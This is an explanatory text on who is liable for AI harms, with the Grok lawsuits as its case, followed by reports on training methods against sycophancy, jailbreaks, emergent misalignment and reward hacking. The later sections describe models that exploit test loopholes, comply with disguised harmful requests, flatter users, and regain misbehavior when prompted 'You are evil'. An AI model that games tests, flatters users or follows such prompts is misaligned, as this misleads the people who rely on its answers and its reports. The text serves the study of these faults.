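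xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026), and wants the user to cover its losses if any alleged victims sue the company. Tech Brew compares the case with a 2024 suit in which Microsoft accused a group of stealing access credentials and hacking an image generator. There is no evidence that the man sued by xAI hacked anything. He allegedly typed requests into a product that the company offered to the public.

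In other proceedings, xAI is accused. A British member of parliament has brought a claim in London, the city of Baltimore has sued under consumer protection law, and prosecutors in Paris have opened an investigation. In November 2026, two American state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies. They blame the spread of illegal and nonconsensual images on the choices that went into building Grok, according to Scripps News in *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether xAI or its users are responsible for such images.

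Replay alone could not settle these cases, even if every allegation were true. The task is illegal, so no neutral request for it exists. There would have been no images without the user's requests, so the user's excess fraction is 100%. If a better-protected system would have refused every version of the request, the fraction for xAI's system is also 100%. Both sides could present accurate causal evidence and still disagree about responsibility.

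xAI reports that it has suspended more than 52,000 accounts and sent more than 73,000 reports to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation cases. These figures are evidence that its safeguards often detect abuse, which supports the company's account of a user who worked to defeat them, but also that xAI knew such attempts were common. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an outside group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days around the start of 2026. A few unusually determined users are unlikely to account for that many images, although many of the images may have been legal.

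xAI's claim against the user also relies on its terms of service, and a company can shift responsibility by contract only if the contract binds the user. In August 2026, a federal judge in California found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. That ruling concerned where another user could bring a privacy suit, so it does not decide the Texas case, but a defendant there might raise a similar argument.

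### The cases for user and developer responsibility

The argument for holding users responsible is strongest when they know what they want and know that it is wrong. These users choose the goal, and the developer of a general-purpose system cannot foresee every plan that millions of people might bring to it. If the developer were held responsible for every deliberate evasion of a reasonable safeguard, it might block many legitimate uses. Most participants in the hacking experiments seem to have partly agreed, since they blamed a user who ordered the crime more than the AI that carried it out.

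The same argument is much weaker for the umbrella author. One sentence about last hopes contributed to the harm, but the author wanted sound advice and did not know that the sentence would change the advice. Many people whom a chatbot encourages in a delusion are in a similar position. They may have sent the first delusional message, but they did not set out to be deceived.

Developers have more control over a model's behavior because they choose the training data and test the model before release. They can also observe thousands of similar conversations and see patterns that no individual user can. Nguyen and colleagues describe two legal routes to holding a company responsible for a system it deploys. One treats the system like an employee. Employers are generally liable for an employee's share of the fault, so a company could not escape liability by pointing to the system's autonomy. The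 other treats the system like a product, for which some laws impose *strict liability*, under which the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. The EU will apply strict liability to AI products released from December 9, 2026. An older American argument for such rules, from a 1944 California case, is that a manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread the cost among its customers.

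These arguments also have limits. Strict product liability usually still requires a defect, and one harmful reply in a million conversations may not prove that there is one. The company that deploys a system may not be the one that trained it, as with the coaching app, so control may be divided between them. And a rule that made developers pay all damages would give users who intend harm less reason to stop.

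A court can hold both parties responsible, the user for deliberately seeking an illegal image and the developer for releasing a system that produced it too easily. To judge how easily, the court would need to know how often the system produces such images in response to ordinary requests, persistent requests and expert attacks. The developer usually has the original model, the system prompt and the logs, while the user may have only screenshots. If the user must prove causation without access to the developer's evidence, the user could lose the case before anyone reruns the conversation.

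## Training experiments that change one part and leave the other

A developer that wants to prevent harmful replies has to decide what to retrain. Take Models A and B from the first umbrella example, and suppose that an honest assessment of the plan would score 4 out of 10 for warmth. Both models flatter the invested author equally, but no single change in training fixes both:

| | Model A (detached, invested) | Model B (detached, invested) |
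|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8, 8 | 4, 8 |
| After making every reply 4 points cooler | 4, 4 | 0, 4 |
| After teaching the model to answer invested authors like detached ones | 8, 8 | 4, 4 |

Making every reply cooler corrects Model A but makes Model B unfairly harsh to detached authors. Removing the reaction to the author's tone corrects Model B but doesn't help Model A. A fault that every user sees therefore calls for a change in default behavior, while one that only some users see calls for a change in responsiveness. If the praise comes from the coaching app's instruction to keep founders motivated, the operator can edit that instruction, and the model doesn't need retraining.

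Knowing when in training a fault appears also helps. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants, and found two kinds with different origins. One kind, giving up a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained version, so post-training is the natural place to look for its cause. When the objection named another answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Uncertainty does not seem to make these models give in, so making them more certain of their facts would probably not help.

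### Which reactions developers want to keep

Not every reaction to a user is a fault. OpenAI divides the rules in its Model Spec by how a user or operator can override them:

| Kind of rule | What can override it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Nothing that a user or operator writes | Not contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm |
| User-level default | An explicit instruction | Truthfulness and objectivity |
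| Guideline-level default | An explicit instruction or an implicit cue | Tone and style |

Most of the rules are adjustable because OpenAI wants to maximize users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible, according to the October 2025 version of the document (OpenAI, 2025).

By this standard, a desperate message from the umbrella author may make the reply gentler but should not make it more optimistic about the shop. If the author explicitly asks for a one-sided sales pitch, the content may change too. OpenAI wants such changes to follow explicit instructions so that users know the content has shifted.

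In the experiments on political askers, models moved toward Republican answers because the asker mentioned being a conservative Republican. By the same standard, only an explicit instruction should change those answers, and the mention was an implicit cue. A developer could defend the shift only by arguing that the asker's introduction amounted to an instruction.

The Model Spec describes the behavior OpenAI is aiming for, and the company acknowledges that its models do not fully match it. Training cannot cover every situation, and what a model learns in one situation can carry over to others in unintended ways. Both problems appear in the experiments below.

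### Teaching a model to ignore a cue

*Consistency training* reduces a model's responsiveness to cues that should not matter. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied it in four steps:

1. Take a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question.
2. Write a second version with an irrelevant cue, such as a user's remark that they like one of the wrong answers.
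3. Before training starts, have the model answer the clean prompt.
4. Train the model to give that same answer when the cue is present.

The training target is the model's own answer, so nobody has to write a correct one, and the training should leave the model's default behavior roughly unchanged. A researcher would use the same two prompts to measure sycophancy, by comparing the model's answers to them. The training is meant to eliminate the difference between those answers.

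Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, express the goal as an equation:

*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is the clean prompt, *g* adds the cue, and *f* is the model's behavior. They argue that ordinary training is poorly suited to this goal because it scores each answer separately. Two sycophantic answers may each look reasonable alone, and the problem is visible only when someone compares them.

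Irpan and colleagues tested two versions of the method. The *output version*, which earlier researchers had introduced, trains the model to write the same words as it did for the clean prompt. The *activation version* trains it to have the same internal activations while it reads the text that the two prompts share:

loss = average of ‖*h*(prompt with cue) − *h*₀(clean prompt)‖²

Here *h* are the activations of the model being trained and *h*₀ are those of the original model. The average is over all layers and all positions in the text that both prompts end with. Like activation capping, this version acts on the model's activations, but it changes the model permanently instead of correcting it while it writes.

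Before training anything this way, the researchers checked that the activations affected the model's answers. They copied the clean prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B while it read the prompt with the cue. The share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong answer rose from 49% to 86%. Copying the activations from only one layer raised the share to 65%.

They then trained five models for each of two problems, sycophancy and harmful requests. For sycophancy, they tested the models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For harmful requests, each training pair consisted of a request that the model refused when it was stated plainly and a version that had got around the model's safeguards, with the refusal as the target.

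| Model | Avoided the user's wrong answer: before, output version, activation version | Complied with disguised harmful requests: before, output version, activation version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49%, 62%, 64% | 54%, 2%, 17% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70%, 80%, 82% | 71%, 4%, 14% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62%, 74%, 73% | 89%, 34%, 72% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68%, 80%, 80% | 76%, 11%, 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86%, 89%, 87% | 68%, 3%, 52% |

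The two versions reduced sycophancy about equally in most of the models, but the output version was much better at stopping models from complying with harmful requests. Gemini, the strongest model, improved only slightly on sycophancy, and its one-point improvement with the activation version could be due to chance.

On ordinary questions without a cue, Gemma 3 27B answered 81.4% correctly before training and 82.3% or 83.3% afterward, depending on the version. Training therefore changed how the model responded to the user's suggestion but hardly changed its default accuracy. Using the model's own answers as training targets was important for this. When the researchers instead trained Gemini on targets written by the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its default accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

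Training separated the two parts less cleanly for harmful requests. After training with the output version, Gemini answered only 73% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 98%. With the activation version, it still answered 95%. The researchers had selected settings partly for safety, and they expect that adding harmless requests to the training would help. Still, a developer who reported only the drop from 68% to 3% would miss that ordinary users could have considerably more of their harmless requests go unanswered.

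### Learning from the model's own attempts

The output version has the model copy answers from a fixed collection. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this encourages a model to memorize the wording of the examples. In their alternative, the model answers the prompt with the cue itself, and a frozen copy of the original model evaluates that answer as if it had received the clean prompt. For each piece of text in the answer, they compute:

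difference = ln *p*(piece, given the cue) − ln *p*₀(piece, given the clean prompt)

Suppose the model in training gives a 60% probability to a word that agrees with the user, and the frozen copy, which sees no cue, gives it 10%. The log probabilities differ by ln 6, or about 1.8, and training makes the word less likely. When the two probabilities match, training makes no correction. The model generates new answers at every step, so the corrections apply to its current mistakes.

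Across three models, the original versions chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time. The copying method lowered this to 11.2%, and the new method lowered it to 8.1%. The new method also largely preserved general ability, whereas copying lowered a math test score by 28 points in one case. Against an automated attacker trained separately for each model, the new method prevented nearly 99% of harmful replies. The comparison with copying is unclear because the paper's abstract reports that copying prevented 87% of harmful replies, while its introduction reports that the attacker succeeded 87% of the time.

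The 15.4% overstates the effect of the cue, because a model may choose the same wrong answer when nobody suggests it. Han and colleagues therefore also use a *biased reasoning rate*, which subtracts how often the model gives that answer to the clean prompt. If a model chose the suggested answer in 15% of cases with the cue and 5% without it, the rate would be 10 points, and only those 10 points would be responsiveness. Better knowledge of the subject might remove the other 5 points, but consistency training probably would not.

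The same procedure can change a default if the extra text goes to the frozen copy instead. In another test, the copy's system prompt contained a relevant safety fact and the prompt of the model in training did not, so the training taught the model to mention such facts without a reminder. This worked better than copying in two of three models and equally well in the third. Whether training changes a default or a reaction therefore depends on which prompt supplies the target.

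### Responsiveness to different kinds of pressure

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares the output and activation versions with two new ones on five open models. One new version matches the model's *attention*, meaning how much it draws on each earlier part of the text. On one test of sycophancy, this version reduced the rate of biased reasoning to about 2% of its original level, substantially better than the output version. It also produced the largest improvement on harmful requests, although its lead over the activation version was within the margin of error.

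The ranking reversed for a different problem. Gemma 3 27B tends to produce increasingly distressed text when a user keeps rejecting its answers. The output version nearly eliminated this, while all three methods that match internal states made it worse. The researchers suggest that matching internal states works when a misleading cue is added to an otherwise identical question, but that training on the replies themselves works better when the problem develops over a whole conversation.

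Training against one kind of pressure also changed how the model reacted to others. After the output version taught Gemma 3 27B to stay calm under rejection, the model's frustration score fell from 4.50 to 0.54 on a 10-point scale, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 49% to 87%. The researchers attribute the rise to the model having learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to someone who keeps asking for something dangerous.

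Training the same model on harmful requests had a beneficial effect that was just as hard to predict. It reduced the model's biased reasoning rate to 42% of the original, although the training contained no examples of sycophancy. Yet the success rate of harmful requests went from 49% to 51%. These cross-tests used a single model, so other models may not show exactly the same transfers. But they show that a developer cannot raise or lower a model's responsiveness to all cues at once, and has to choose one cue and then check how the model reacts to others.

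### When the clean answer contains the fault

A model can be perfectly consistent and still behave badly, for example by praising every business plan or giving the same reply to every message. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend training for consistency together with an ordinary measure of quality.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested how consistency training affects models that already have a fault. They gave open models one of four faults, then applied seven methods, including the output and activation versions. To create sycophancy, they trained models on math problems in which the user's answer was always correct and the model confirmed it. Many of the models then also confirmed wrong answers.

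| Fault | Change with the output version | Change with the activation version |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (passing a test without doing the task properly) | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehavior after training on narrow bad examples) | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

The activation version reduced sycophancy in 2 of 20 runs. The output version reduced it in 7 of 20, which is not clearly different from chance. Across all seven methods, only a quarter of the runs reduced it.

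The contrast with Irpan and colleagues comes largely from the starting models. Their study began with ordinary assistants, whose clean answers were usually not sycophantic. The later study began with models that were already sycophantic, so their clean answers often were too, according to Africa and Mani. Model A in the umbrella example has the same problem, since its answer to the detached author is already too warm.

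This explanation is plausible, but in the published example the clean prompt only asks for a calculation, so the model has no wrong answer from a user to confirm. If the fault carried over, it must have done so in a more general form, such as automatic praise. Africa and Mani did notice that the sycophantic replies followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking varied widely. They think consistency training suppresses unstable faults and reinforces stable ones.

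Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 models without post-training, but the average change in the post-trained versions was −0.2 points. The training may therefore be less risky for finished assistants than the headline results suggest. However, all of these models had artificial faults, and a naturally sycophantic assistant might react differently.

As a side effect, average compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a separate test scored from 0 to 1, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Africa and Mani recommend correcting sycophancy before consistency training and repeating safety tests afterward. In the umbrella example, a developer would first lower Model A's default and then teach it to ignore the author's tone.

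### Tying a bad habit to an instruction

Training data sometimes show a bad habit that the developer cannot easily remove. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds an instruction to every training example asking for the habit, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The aim is for the model to show the habit only when given that instruction. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the idea separately, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

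Tan and colleagues trained models on answers to math problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught a model both habits. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it after training, GPT-4.1 answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the added instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

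This is probably because training changes a model most when the model gave the training text a low probability. A common measure of the error is −ln *p*, where *p* is that probability. Suppose a model gives a Spanish reply a probability of 1% without the instruction and 90% with it. The error is 4.6 without the instruction and 0.1 with it, so training with the instruction should do little to make the model more inclined to speak Spanish in general. The instruction doesn't make the capitals more likely, so the model still has to learn them.

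The separation depended on the system prompt used in testing. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the model trained with the Spanish instruction wrote capitalized English 75% of the time if the system prompt included a request to be concise, but only 35% of the time with the plain prompt "You are a helpful assistant". For the model trained without the instruction, the figures were 2% and 1%. In GPT-4.1, the Spanish instruction also weakened the habit of writing in capitals, and the researchers could not explain why.

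A more serious test involved emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to write insecure code may also start to express hostility toward people, even in conversations unrelated to programming. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this wider misbehavior across three datasets when the models were tested without the instruction. They still wrote insecure code, probably because the instruction described a malicious character and not a programming habit.

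The instruction has to describe the behavior. An instruction of similar length and wording that did not mention the fault had no protective effect. Small changes in wording also mattered. Instructions with the word "malicious" nearly eliminated the misbehavior, but "You are evil" was much less effective.

Wichers and colleagues applied the method to sycophancy in Gemma 2B, using math problems like those that Africa and Mani later used. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" during training made the model less likely to confirm wrong answers afterward. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Most instructions that asked for praise reduced praise but not false agreement. This fits the evidence from inside models that flattery and agreement with false claims are largely separate tendencies, so a developer has to know which one the training instruction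 should name.

Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing an instruction by testing, before training, how strongly each candidate produces the bad behavior. In four settings, the strength of the behavior correlated with how well the instruction later protected the model, with correlations between .57 and .90. The test failed for a base model that did not yet follow instructions. The method also requires the developer to know about the bad behavior in advance.

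### What happens when the instruction returns

An inoculated model can still produce the wider misbehavior. Tan and colleagues brought it back fairly easily with a system prompt such as "You are evil". It also returned to some degree under "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code", though neither prompt calls for hostility. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they tested more likely to follow instructions to produce the bad behavior.

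Inoculation can therefore improve a model's default behavior while making its responsiveness worse. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who can supply the instruction. It may be acceptable in a product whose operator controls the system prompt and whose users make ordinary requests, but it is riskier in an open model, because anyone who runs it can write the system prompt.

Both original papers tested only training on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and receives a score for each, so an instruction to misbehave also affects how much the model misbehaves during training. One instruction in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) is to exploit flaws in the tests whenever possible, on the grounds that this is helpful because it would reveal the flaws to the developer.

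*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two Qwen models in a reinforcement learning testbed exploited a loophole in the tests nearly 100% of the time while an instruction pointed to it. The exploitation almost disappeared after the researchers removed the instruction. A model that nearly always takes a shortcut in training may learn less about the real task, so a developer would also want to measure how many problems it solves honestly. Gautam and colleagues report that another team has used inoculation against emergent misalignment that arose from reward hacking in production training.

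Gautam and colleagues also tested a way to remove the leftover trigger. They inoculated three models against emergent misalignment from harmful training data, then used consistency training to teach them to answer prompts containing the inoculation instruction as they had answered without it. Misaligned answers stayed rare without the instruction and fell to near zero with it. Paraphrases of the instruction also lost most of their effect.

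This two-step result is good evidence that distinguishing default behavior from responsiveness is useful in practice. Inoculation reduced the models' misbehavior without the instruction. Consistency training then reduced the instruction's effect and left the default unchanged. A researcher who tested the models only without the instruction would have missed this second change. The order also matters, because consistency training would have had misaligned answers to copy if the default had still been misaligned.

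### Checking which part changed

A developer should test a retrained model both with and without the cue, but the results may hold only for cues like those used in training. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with four consistency methods. The cue was a remark such as "I believe the answer is B", placed before the answer options. Training usually reduced the cue's influence a great deal when the remark came before the options, but much less when it came after them. It would therefore have done little to stop the models from following an opinion that a user stated at the end of a message.

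Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. That is the intended result when a suggestion contains no evidence, since a model should not agree with a bare guess just because it is right. But some users know more than the model does. If the umbrella author has run a shop in the town for ten years and says it rains there every afternoon in summer, the assistant should take that seriously. If a test includes only mistaken users, researchers cannot tell whether the model has stopped deferring to users' opinions or stopped using the information they provide.

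The choice of clean prompt needs checking as well. If a model infers from a bare survey question that the asker is progressive, as Törnberg and Schimmel suspect, its clean answer is already tailored to a progressive. Training the model to give everyone that answer would close the gap between its replies to conservatives and progressives, but both groups would get the answer tailored to progressives.
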